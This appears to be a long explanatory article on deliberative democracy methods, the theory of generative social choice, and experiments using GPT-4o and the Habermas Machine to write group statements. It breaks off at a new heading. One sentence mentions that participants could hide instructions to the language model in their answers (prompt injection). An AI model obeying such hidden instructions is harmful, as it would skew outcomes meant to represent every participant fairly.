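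These problems affect the groups more than the votes on individual statements. If 80% of the people who saw a statement agreed with it, that remains true however the software groups them. The points of agreement between groups are less reliable because they depend on where the software draws the boundaries. Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomised trial in which people felt that a summary using a method from voting theory represented them better than a Polis summary did.

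### A weekend of deliberation

Participants in a *deliberative poll* talk to each other, unlike those on Polis. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, spend a few days discussing the issues and questioning experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes an event called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the event. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without attending. According to The Island 360's *Out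 of Left Field*, the organisers raised $3 million for the event, or about $5,700 per participant.

Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals and moved significantly closer on 20 of them. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US fell from 79% to 40%. The control group barely changed. Democrats' feelings towards the other party also warmed by 13 points and Republicans' by 14, according to NORC's *America in One Room*.

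Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024) surveyed the participants again ten months later. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals, using a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
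| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Most of the change on immigration, foreign policy and the economy had disappeared. Participants overall were still slightly more liberal than before, but the difference was no longer clear once the researchers compared it with changes in the control group. Deliberation did have lasting effects on whether and how people voted in the 2020 election.

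Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal doesn't matter for public consultation, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. People later return to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter campaign, and forget much of what they heard. This argument is reasonable if people's views were better informed at the end of the weekend. But the same pattern would appear if people had gone along with a friendly group and then returned to what they really thought. The confidential questionnaire makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

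Self-selection also weakens the comparison with the control group. NORC, which recruited the voters, randomly assigned them to the two groups before inviting anyone. But according to Participedia, 2,741 people in the group eligible for the event answered the first questionnaire, and only 526 attended. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be more open to changing their minds. The weekend almost certainly caused the shift among those who went, since the control group's views were so steady, but it might have had less effect on everyone else.

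The questionnaire is the main limitation for finding unlisted options, because all 47 proposals in it came from candidates and other policymakers. If a group in Dallas thought of a better immigration policy, the questionnaire did not measure how many people supported it.

### An assembly that writes its own proposal

A *citizens' assembly* ends with a joint recommendation, so its members can support something that was not on the original list. In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia gathered 160 residents, nearly all chosen by lot, to decide whether it needed a new voting system. They met on weekends over most of a year, spending the first few months learning about voting systems, then hearing from the public and working out a proposal. The assembly cost about C$5.5 million, or roughly C$34,000 per member.

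Members compared two alternatives in detail and voted 123 to 31 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts with several seats. They then voted 146 to 7 to recommend it to the province. Few residents would have named this system in a survey beforehand, and most had probably never heard of it.

The province held a referendum on the proposal in 2005, and 57.7% voted for it, just short of the 60% the government required. Most voters had taken no part in the discussions, so this is unusually good evidence that an assembly had found something the wider public would accept. But in a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%. The 2005 ballot had asked whether to adopt the assembly's recommendation, while the 2009 ballot asked voters to choose between the old system and the new one. The campaigns also differed, so the fall can't be attributed to the wording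 alone.

No control group answered the same question without deliberating, so the assembly's effect on its members' opinions is less clear than in the Dallas experiment. A controlled comparison would also be harder to design, because researchers can give people who stayed at home a fixed questionnaire but can't easily ask them to draft a voting system.

### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, argues that pursuing any two of three democratic goals makes the third harder to achieve. The goals are *political equality* (everyone's views count equally), *participation* (as many people as possible take part) and *deliberation* (people think the issues through).

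A referendum counts every vote equally and is open to millions of people, but many of them will have spent little time on the question. A deliberative poll gives everyone a similar chance of being selected and gives those selected time to think, but very few people take part. An open public meeting lets anyone join the discussion, but people with free time and strong opinions tend to dominate it.

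Cost is one reason for the conflict. A weekend like the one in Dallas costs $5,700 per person, so giving one to 150 million American voters would cost about $855 billion. Moving online removes the cost of travel and venues. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Stanford platform that hosted dozens of deliberations between 2018 and 2025. Software manages the small groups, so organisers don't have to train a moderator for each one. But taking part still requires several hours, and many people won't give up that much time.

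Online deliberations need control groups just as in-person ones do. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined three large deliberations on the Stanford platform, including one about safety in the metaverse, a proposed network of virtual worlds. One of the three had no control group, so the researchers couldn't tell how opinions would have changed without discussion.

Other projects combine a large online stage with a smaller meeting. Austria's climate assembly met over six weekends in 2022, alongside five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants in total. In vTaiwan's consultation on AI, people first voted on Polis. At a workshop, participants then voted on the most divisive statements, heard from members of different opinion groups, and voted again. Some workshop participants hadn't taken part online, so a difference between the Polis and workshop results might come from who attended.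 Comparing the two workshop votes is a better test of what discussion changed.

Inviting a random sample can make online participation more equal because it doesn't rely on whoever hears about a website, although people can still decline the invitation. Anthropic used Polis with a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to draft principles for a language model. We the People, a national project inspired by Bowling Green, recruited around 2,500 people, five from each congressional district, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*.

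Interest in these methods is growing as governments consider how to regulate AI. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, Frazier (2026) notes that demand for regulation has surged but that polls show only broadly which rules people want. An assembly could work out a more specific proposal, but it would depend heavily on its experts because most members would know little about how AI companies train or test their models.

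### Organisers still shape the options

Critics object that organisers and experts keep much of the power these methods are supposed to give participants, by choosing the question, the speakers and the reading material. British Columbia's assembly could recommend a voting system but could not decide to spend the money on hospitals instead. In a typical Polis conversation, the organisers wrote 23 statements before it opened. In New York, the office writing the sustainability plan also decided which ideas people could vote on, and rejected 220 of the 464 submitted.

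Organisers can't hand-pick a random sample, so if they want a particular result, they have to persuade ordinary people who owe them nothing. Deliberative polls also use advisers with opposing views to check that the reading material is fair. Both safeguards help, but they mostly concern who answers and whether the arguments are balanced. A short list of policies can still leave out the one people would have liked most, even when the arguments about the listed policies are balanced.

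An open agenda addresses the problem more directly. At the Brexit assembly, organisers added an option after members took an interest in it, and that option won the migration vote. But the organisers had to agree to add it. On Polis, conversation organisers rejected about 45% of all statements that participants submitted, although the rate in a typical conversation was 14% to 30%.

Gelauff looked at 1,212 statements that organisers removed after at least ten other people had voted on them. These received noticeably more passes than similar statements, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that organisers mostly removed statements people found unclear or irrelevant, rather than unpopular opinions. The analysis doesn't cover statements that organisers blocked before anyone voted, where censorship would be hardest to detect.

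Experts may have more influence than moderators, because members of an assembly often start with little knowledge of the subject. A few years after British Columbia's assembly, Ontario gave a similar one nearly the same task. Its members recommended a different voting system, in which people vote for both a local candidate and a party. The two provinces may have had different needs, or the experts may have presented the alternatives differently. With only one assembly in each province, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

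Running several assemblies on the same question with different experts would help show whether the choice of experts affects what people propose, but it would be very expensive. A similar test is cheap on Polis. Organisers could randomly split participants between two separate conversations, start each with different statements, and see whether people end up writing and supporting the same proposals.

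## Theory: guarantees when new alternatives can be generated

Assemblies and wiki surveys let people add to a list, but the final vote covers only the options that somebody wrote. *Generative social choice* is a theory of what a voting procedure could guarantee if it could write any option. Fish and colleagues developed it to find small sets of statements that represent a group's opinions, such as their five statements on abortion. They assume a machine that answers certain questions perfectly, and prove what a procedure using it would achieve. How close a language model comes to that machine has to be tested by experiment.

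The model has n people and a set of all possible statements on a topic, which may be infinite. Person i would give statement α the rating u_i(α). The procedure must produce a slate of k statements, but at the start it has only a list of the people and the number k. It can learn about statements and ratings through two kinds of query:

- A *prediction query* takes a person and a statement, and returns the rating that the person would give.
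- A *writing query* takes a group of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible.

The number r sets how many people the statement has to appeal to. In a group of ten, r = 10 means finding the statement whose lowest rating is highest, so everyone has to find it tolerable. With r = 1, one person loving the statement is enough, whatever the other nine think.

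### Balanced justified representation

A slate of k statements has one statement for every n/k people, so a group of that size has a fair claim to one of them. *Balanced justified representation* makes this precise. A slate passes if there is some way to match people to its statements, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group S, statement α and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

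1. S has at least n/k members.
2. u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S.
3. u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S, where ω(i) is the statement matched to person i.

In other words, if every member of a group large enough to deserve a statement is matched to one they rate below θ, then no statement α exists that all of them would rate at θ or higher. Here α can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has proposed.

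The matching has to be balanced, or a small group could take up most of the slate. Suppose there are three people and three places. Two people agree only with A and its near-copy A′, and the third agrees only with B and B′. On the slate A, B, B′, everyone agrees with something, but two of the three places suit only one person. A balanced matching assigns one of the first two people to B or B′, and that person, who makes up a third of the population, can object by proposing A′.

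Balanced justified representation counts only each person's rating of the statement matched to them. Some other fairness tests add up a person's ratings of the whole slate, which Fish and colleagues think would reward vagueness. Suppose two people each have a statement that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and there are two bland statements that both people rate 2. Adding up ratings favours the bland pair, by 4 points to 3 for each person, but balanced justified representation requires the two specific statements. Counting only one statement per person makes sense for a summary of opinions, but less so for a list of policies, since all the policies affect everyone.

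### The procedure step by step

Fish and colleagues prove that a simple procedure always produces a slate that passes:

1. Give the writing query everyone who is still unmatched, with r set to n/k, rounded up.
2. Add the resulting statement to the slate.
3. Use prediction queries to find the n/k people who rate it highest, match them to it and set them aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining people until the slate has k statements.

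Suppose six people need a slate of two statements, so each statement should represent three people. To keep the example small, only three statements are possible.

| Statement | Ratings by persons 1 to 6 | Third-highest rating, all six | Third-highest rating, persons 4 to 6 | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0, 0, 0, 6, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

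In the first round, X has the best third-highest rating. Person 4's rating of 6 for Y is the highest in the table, but it doesn't help Y because only the third-highest rating counts. The procedure adds X to the slate and sets aside persons 1 to 3. Among the other three, Y does best, so the slate is X and Y.

Everyone rates their matched statement at least 4, so nobody would object that Z was left out. A slate of X and Z would fail because persons 4 to 6 all rate Y at least 4 and rate both X and Z below 4.

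If the slate has room for only one statement, r is 6 and the procedure picks Z, the compromise. Depending on k, the same ratings produce either statements representing two opposed camps or one statement that everyone finds passable. Whoever sets k has some of the power that an agenda-setter has over a fixed list.

With one statement, though, the fairness test is easy to pass. A statement fails only if all six people are dissatisfied, because no smaller group is large enough to object. X alone would pass because persons 1 to 3 like it. The test therefore doesn't require a compromise like Z. The procedure picks Z because Z has the highest minimum rating.

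### Why the guarantee covers statements nobody has written

The proof starts with any group of at least n/k people who all rate some statement α at θ or higher. Before the first round that sets aside a member of this group, the whole group is still unmatched. The writing query in that round could therefore return α, which at least n/k unmatched people rate at θ or higher. The statement it does return must do at least as well, so everyone set aside in that round rates it at θ or higher. At least one of them belongs to the group, so the group's members can't all be matched to statements they rate below θ.

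The argument doesn't require anyone to have thought of α. In the school budget vote, the board benefited because there was no 5 million proposal, but here nobody can benefit from a missing statement, because the writing query searches all possible statements. The procedure is also fast, taking five writing queries and 300 prediction queries for 100 people and five statements.

However, the proof protects only one member of each group. A stronger guarantee would say that no group of n/k people can all prefer some other statement to the one they have, whatever the threshold. Fish and colleagues show that this is sometimes impossible, using an example with six people and three places on the slate. Three of the people rate three statements like this:

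| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The other three people have the same pattern of ratings for three statements of their own, and neither trio likes anything on the other's list. The slate has only three places, so one trio gets at most one statement. If that statement is A, persons 2 and 3 both prefer B, and two people are enough to deserve a statement. If it is B or C, two people again prefer another statement, so every slate gives some group a reason to object.

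### When the writing query sees too few people

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a single query can't include the views of a million people.

Suppose there are 100 people and five places, but a writing query can include at most 16 people. All 100 approve of one popular statement. Every group of up to 16 also has a narrow statement that only its members approve. Within that group, the narrow statement does as well as the popular one, so a query may return the narrow one. The procedure may therefore never find the popular statement, however many queries it makes. Five narrow statements satisfy at most 80 people, and the remaining people, at least 20, are enough to object.

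If the query can include 20 people, the procedure can succeed by trying every possible group of 20, but there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups. Fish and colleagues prove that no method avoids this problem in general, even if each query can include an eighth of the population.

To see why, suppose 10,000 people belong to five hidden camps of about 2,000, and each camp has a statement that all its members approve. Every possible set of 500 people also has a narrow statement of its own. A query about 1,250 people will usually include about 250 from each camp, so it returns a narrow statement that satisfies 500 of them rather than a camp's statement that satisfies about 250. Ten narrow statements satisfy at most 5,000 people, which leaves at least 5,000 spread over the five camps. At least one camp therefore has 1,000 or more unsatisfied members, enough to deserve one of the ten places. The procedure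 could avoid this only by happening to query a group with far more people than usual from one camp, and guaranteeing that would take more than 10³⁵ queries.

### How simpler opinions make sampling work

These examples are contrived, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. For every possible group, there must be a statement that appeals to its members and to nobody else. Real opinions have more structure. For instance, a statement that appeals to both the far left and the far right will often appeal to some people in between.

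The *VC dimension*, a concept from machine learning theory, measures how freely statements can pick out groups of people. A statement picks out the people whose rating of it reaches a chosen threshold, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people for which statements can pick out every subset. Suppose opinions lie on a line from left to right, and people give higher ratings to statements closer to their own position. With two people, statements can pick out both, either one alone, or neither. With three, no statement can pick out the two at the ends without the one in the middle, so the VC dimension is 2. If opinions vary in three dimensions instead of one, it is 4. In the contrived examples, it grows with the population.

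A low VC dimension makes it safe to write statements for a random sample. A poll of random people gives a good estimate of support for any one statement. But among infinitely many statements, one may happen to suit the people in the sample and hardly anyone else, and a writing query would find it. A low VC dimension makes this unlikely because it limits the number of possible patterns of support.

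Fish and colleagues therefore change the procedure so that each round draws a new random sample, drops anyone already matched, and gives the rest to the writing query. It also aims for slightly less support than before, to allow for sampling error. If d is the VC dimension and δ is the acceptable chance of failure, the sample has to be a constant times

k⁴ × (d + ln(k/δ))

The margin for error is 1/(4k²) of the population. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the sample has to grow with the square of k², which is k⁴.

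The required sample size doesn't depend on the total population, so it would be the same for a city or a continent, but it is very large. For five statements, a VC dimension of 4 and a 1% chance of failure, the version of the formula in the proof gives about 100,000 people, multiplied by a further constant greater than 1. That would be far too much text for a typical language model to read at once. The formula covers the worst case, and much smaller samples may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In their study, Fish and colleagues ran the basic procedure on all 100 participants rather than a sample.

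Related work on elections suggests that large slates need large samples. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, studies how many randomly chosen voters are needed to pick a representative committee of k candidates from a fixed list. A sample that grows roughly as k⁴ is always enough, and in some elections it has to grow at least as fast as k³. Doubling the committee can therefore require at least eight times as many voters. For real ballots from votes on city budgets, smaller samples were enough than in the worst case. Kehne's problem is harder in one respect, because the method uses only the sampled voters' ballots, whereas Fish and colleagues' procedure still predicts how everyone would rate each chosen statement.

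### Imperfect queries and a word limit

The original proof requires an exactly correct answer to every query. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, allow for mistakes and replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total length of the slate, so nobody has to decide the number of statements in advance.

Each person controls an equal share of the words. With 80 people and a limit of 160 words, that is two words each, so a 40-word statement needs 20 supporters. The new procedure starts at the highest rating and works down, trying short statements before longer ones at each level. The writing query looks for the statement within the allowed length that the most unmatched people would rate at that level or above. If those supporters' combined shares cover the statement's length, the procedure adds it and sets those people aside.

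The queries can be wrong in four ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Predicted ratings are off by up to β points | β = 1 |
| Supporters rate the new statement up to δ points below the level requested | δ = 1 |
| The new statement has only a share γ of the supporters that the best one would have | γ = 0.8 |
| The search covers only statements up to a share μ of the allowed length | μ = 0.9 |

With these errors, the procedure still guarantees a weaker form of balanced justified representation. A group has grounds to object only if it is 1/(γμ) times the usual size and all its members rate their matched statements more than 2β + δ points below the threshold. β counts twice because predictions can be too low for a statement that would have suited the group and too high for the statement a member is matched to.

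In the example, the group would have to be 1.39 times the usual size, and the shortfall would have to be more than 3 points, or over half of the 0-to-6 scale that Fish and colleagues used for abortion. A slate would still pass if its statements captured a group's views only "well" (3) when another possible statement would capture them "exceptionally" (6). For thresholds of 3 or less, the guarantee would rule out nothing. β is the largest error in any prediction, not the average, so a few very bad predictions can make the guarantee useless even if most are accurate.

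Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can reduce the 2β + δ term in the guarantee, and that for long slates none can do much better on group size. A stronger guarantee would therefore need better queries. Slates are often more representative than the guarantee requires, and in simulations with 60 artificial people who had opinions on five issues, they were much more representative.

Researchers can run the procedure without knowing how large the errors are, which helps because some errors are very hard to measure. They can check a prediction by asking the person, but to check whether a language model has written the best possible statement, they would have to know what that statement is. In practice, nobody knows γ for a real model, so nobody can say exactly how strong the guarantee is.

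### Guarantees for a single statement

Groups often want one statement that everyone can accept. Balanced justified representation is little help in finding one, since X alone would satisfy it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the *proportional veto core*, which the economist Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. It gives every group power to block statements in proportion to its size. For example, a group containing 30% of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and these make up more than 70% of all alternatives.

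With infinitely many statements, "70% of the alternatives" has no obvious meaning. Chooi and colleagues give it one by assigning each statement a probability, such as the chance that a given language model would write it in response to a given prompt. A group making up a share s of the people can block a statement if the statements they all prefer to it have a total probability above 1 − s + ε, where ε is a small allowance for error.

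In the example with six people, ignoring ε, the result depends on those probabilities:

| Probability of X, Y and Z | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | Persons 4 to 6 block it | Persons 1 to 3 block it | Survives |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | Survives | Persons 1 to 3 block it | Persons 1 to 3 block it |

In the first row, persons 1 to 3 are half the group, so they can block a statement if they all prefer alternatives that together have more than half of the total probability. They can't block Z, because the only statement they prefer to it is X, which has a probability of one third. If the language model writes X 60% of the time, they can block Z. X then counts as common ground, although nobody's opinion has changed and half the people rate X 0.

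Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities must be broadly acceptable to the people involved. They suggest using a politically neutral model, or picking a person at random and having a model write from that person's point of view. They also argue that the probabilities can protect minorities. If a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, any minority of more than 1% that prefers the summaries can block the insult.

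In Chooi and colleagues' method, a language model writes a batch of statements, and then randomly chosen people each remove the one they like least until one is left. The batch has to grow roughly as 1/ε², whatever the size of the population, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. For an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 10,800 statements, far more than anyone would read. Again, much smaller samples seem to be enough in practice. In simulations with 100 invented people and 100 statements, a similar method that used only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements nearly always picked a statement that no group could block.

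This approach needs much less from the language model than Fish and colleagues' does, because the model only has to write typical statements instead of finding the best one. But the guarantee then depends on what the model tends to write.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026) applies ideas about fairness while a model is generating a statement. One of its methods chooses the statement by lottery. The guarantee applies to the lottery before the draw, so the statement drawn may still suit some people much better than others. Another method searches for the statement that makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, as the writing query does when r includes everyone.

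### Choosing from simulated people's answers

Writing queries take many calls to a language model, which is too slow for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) considers a chatbot that answers contentious questions by consulting simulated people. It might have simulations of 1,000 people from a country and use answers from ten of them.

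A program chooses the answers by giving each person one unit of money and setting the price of each answer at n/k units. It starts with a high rating threshold and gradually lowers it. When the people who rate an answer at or above the threshold have enough money left between them, they buy it. If X, Y and Z were the answers in the earlier example, each would cost 3 units. Persons 1 to 3 would buy X when the threshold reached 5, and the others would buy Y when it reached 4, giving the same slate as before.

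Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample of people is enough for approximate representation of the whole population, and that the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population. But the guarantee compares the chosen answers only with answers that members of the population would give themselves. If nobody would have proposed the compromise Z, leaving it out doesn't violate the guarantee. The proof also assumes a particular mathematical form for people's ratings, and the guarantee weakens as the simulations become less accurate. The last limitation is a serious concern because the digital twins in earlier studies distinguished poorly between people.

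### What the theorems assume

These guarantees need honest input as well as accurate queries. Suppose the six people want a single statement, and person 4 falsely claims to rate Z at 0. All three statements then have a lowest rating of 0, and the procedure could pick any of them. So one person can block a compromise that everyone else was willing to accept. The proofs show that the slate is fair given the ratings in the model, but they don't show that people do best by describing their views truthfully. Someone could also hide instructions to the language model in their written answer, which is called *prompt injection*.

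Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds to object. This check relies on people's votes instead of a model's predictions. But it covers only statements that participants have written, so it loses the theory's main advantage, a guarantee that also covers statements nobody has thought of.

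The basic procedure and the fairness test also compare ratings between people. A threshold of 4 treats one person's 4 as equal to another's, although some people give high ratings easily and others almost never do. Stretching or squeezing the scale in the same way for everyone doesn't change the result, but differences in how people use the scale can.

Most fundamentally, the model gives every person a fixed rating for every possible statement, including statements that don't exist yet. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, point out that voting theory usually treats preferences as fixed, although in reality they emerge through campaigns, media and deliberation. If people form a view of a statement only when they read it, there may be no earlier rating for a model to predict, and their view may change again as they think about it. Suppose persons 1 to 3 rate Z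 at 3 at first and at 6 after discussing it. The slate of X and Y, which passed the test before the discussion, now fails because all three prefer Z to X. Both sets of ratings may be sincere, and the theorems don't determine which to use.

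## Trials of AI-written statements for groups

The guarantees of generative social choice depend on how well the language model writes and predicts. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on both tasks in August 2024, during their pilot on abortion policy.

The participants were 100 US residents recruited online. They matched the population by gender and 2020 vote but were younger on average. They answered four open questions, such as whether abortion should be legal and in which situations they felt unsure, then summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated five example statements, written by GPT-4o before anyone answered, from 0 to 6 for how well each captured their view, and explained each rating. Each person wrote between 124 and 1,324 words and typically took about 26 minutes.

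### Predicting people's ratings

In a held-out test, GPT-4o received everything a person had written and their ratings of four of the five examples, and predicted their rating of the fifth. Across 500 of these predictions, the average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When the true ratings in a pair of predictions differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When two people had rated the same statement differently, GPT-4o correctly identified who liked the statement more 83.3% of the time.

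This is much better than digital twins did at telling people apart. One reason is probably that people had written at length about the exact subject of the statements. Another is that two of the five examples supported legal abortion, and people's ratings of the two correlated at 0.88. When GPT-4o predicted one of these ratings, it could see the other, which nearly revealed the answer. A new compromise that resembles none of the examples may be harder to predict.

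A model's predictions about one person can also contradict each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models descriptions of people's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another. It should also estimate that, if both flights cost the same, a $50 discount on the second would make the traveller indifferent between them. The researchers found large and persistent gaps between these two kinds of estimate. Rating an opinion may be easier than naming a price, but researchers have reason to check whether proxy predictions for statements also depend on how the question is asked.

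### Finding people who could agree

GPT-4o was less successful as a writing query, which has to produce the best statement for a given number of people. Its statements didn't change enough when the researchers altered that number. The task has two parts, picking out people who could agree with one another and writing something for them. GPT-4o struggled with the first and did well at the second, so Fish and colleagues gave the first part to a clustering program:

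1. GPT-4o summarises each person's answers as bullet points, and the researchers pick 50 of these at random.
2. GPT-4o estimates how far each person agrees with each of the 50 points.
3. The clustering program forms groups of people with similar scores.
4. GPT-4o writes a statement for each group. It has to make the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible and leave out anything a member fundamentally disagrees with.
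5. GPT-4o predicts how everyone would rate each statement, and the procedure keeps the best one.

Writing several statements and keeping the best was clearly more reliable than writing only one. In one test, the researchers drew 80 participants at random and looked for a statement that 20 of them would rate highly. A single attempt was often excellent but sometimes poor, while the best of four attempts was almost always good.

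A second test compared GPT-4o's statements with people's own. It used random groups of four and scored each statement by its lowest rating within the group. A GPT-4o statement scored higher than all four members' statements 61% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. However, the ratings in both tests were GPT-4o's predictions, and the participants never saw the statements written for them.

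### How a new sample rated the statements

A new group of 100 US residents rated the final slate of five statements and a second slate, which GPT-4o had written directly from all the original answers. For each slate, the researchers then matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

| Rating of matched statement | Slate from the full procedure | Slate GPT-4o wrote directly |
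|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Below "well" (0–2) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average | 5.31 | 5.15 |

People's average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74, so they weren't just being polite. But just asking GPT-4o for five statements worked nearly as well as the full procedure, with 78 people in the top two categories instead of 84, and a gap that small may be due to chance.

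The full procedure also did somewhat better on the theory's fairness test. In this trial, a slate fails if a group of at least 20 people has grounds to object. The researchers could check each slate only against the statements on the other one. The largest group with grounds to object had 5 people for the full procedure's slate and 9 for the direct slate, so neither failed.

The study lacked several useful comparisons. No person wrote a slate for the new sample to rate, so the study can't show whether a skilled writer would have done better. The new sample didn't rate the original participants' own statements either. GPT-4o probably learned from its training data what positions Americans hold on abortion, so it might have written a good slate without any survey. The researchers could have checked this by showing the new sample the five example statements.

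Three of the five statements on the final slate say almost the same thing, that abortion should be legal and that the decision belongs to the woman. This follows from the fairness rule, because each statement has to represent 20 people and about 60 of the original 100 participants held that view. The slate shows roughly how common each view is, but it contains only three distinct positions. The favorite example of about eight people allowed abortion only in the first trimester, but they were too few to get their own statement.

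### Slates from reviews and comments

In 2025 Boehmer and colleagues tested a newer version called PROSE, which needs only some text from each person and a word limit. They used three sets of 80 online reviews of medicines, and comments by 41 people in an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green. They also included a slate that GPT-4o wrote knowing only the topic. The table shows the average score, from 1 to 6, for how well people's matched statements represented them.

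| Slate | Birth control, evenly spread ratings | Birth control, more extreme ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| GPT-4o, after reading all the texts | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| GPT-4o, knowing only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE did best on all four datasets. For the obesity drug, though, GPT-4o did better when it was given no reviews than when it was given all 80, and PROSE's lead over the slate GPT-4o wrote without reviews could be due to chance. A program can apparently write a plausible summary of opinion without using much of what people said.

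GPT-4o produced these scores too, because the researchers could not contact the people who wrote the texts. To avoid favouring PROSE, they used a different prompt from the one PROSE uses to choose its statements. The two prompts' scores were fairly weakly correlated, which makes the evaluation more independent but also means that at least one prompt predicts people's views poorly.

The researchers also tested each slate against 100 other statements that PROSE had written along the way. Between 5 and 19 of these gave a large enough group grounds to object to PROSE's slate, compared with 13 to 65 for the slate GPT-4o wrote after reading the texts. If the scores are right, PROSE came closer than GPT-4o to the exact guarantee but didn't meet it on any dataset.

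### The Habermas Machine

A slate can give people who disagree separate statements. A *group statement* instead expresses a view that several people can endorse together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system for writing one. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like this:

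1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?"
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A program treats the predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. The members see the leading drafts and rank them for real, which decides the winner.
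5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and runs the simulated election and the real vote again.
6. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other.

The election uses the Schulze method, under which a draft wins if it beats every other draft in one-to-one contests. Suppose the second model predicts these rankings of three drafts:

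| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 and 5 | B, C, A |

A beats B and C by three votes to two and wins, although two people rank it last and nobody ranks B last. If the drafts had included A in three slightly different wordings, members 1 to 3 might each have put a different one first. B would then win a count of first choices with two votes. A version of A would still win under the Schulze method, because each version would beat B and C.

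This rule prevents near-copies from splitting the vote, but it doesn't protect minorities. An earlier version of the system could choose a statement based only on the least satisfied person, which would favour B here. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that such methods have to compare how strongly different people feel, and that people could gain influence by exaggerating. They add that designers who want to give minorities more weight can change the voting rule.

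### Comparing the system with human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

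The AI's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average compared with 105, and people tended to favour longer statements. The AI's statements still had stronger endorsement when the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no better at including the minority's view.

The mediators weren't professionals, and their groups had no round of critiques, so the result shows only that the AI was somewhat better than trained amateurs at writing a first draft. The AI also took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

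The researchers tested the system with different parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement. The election used a small, old model, but the researchers had trained it on people's real rankings, and it outperformed Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had no such training. Newer general-purpose models may have closed that gap.

Critiques helped too. In three rounds of experiments with 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques, then compare statements from a system given the critiques with statements from one that wasn't. People ranked the statements from the system given the critiques higher.

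### Minority views and changes of opinion

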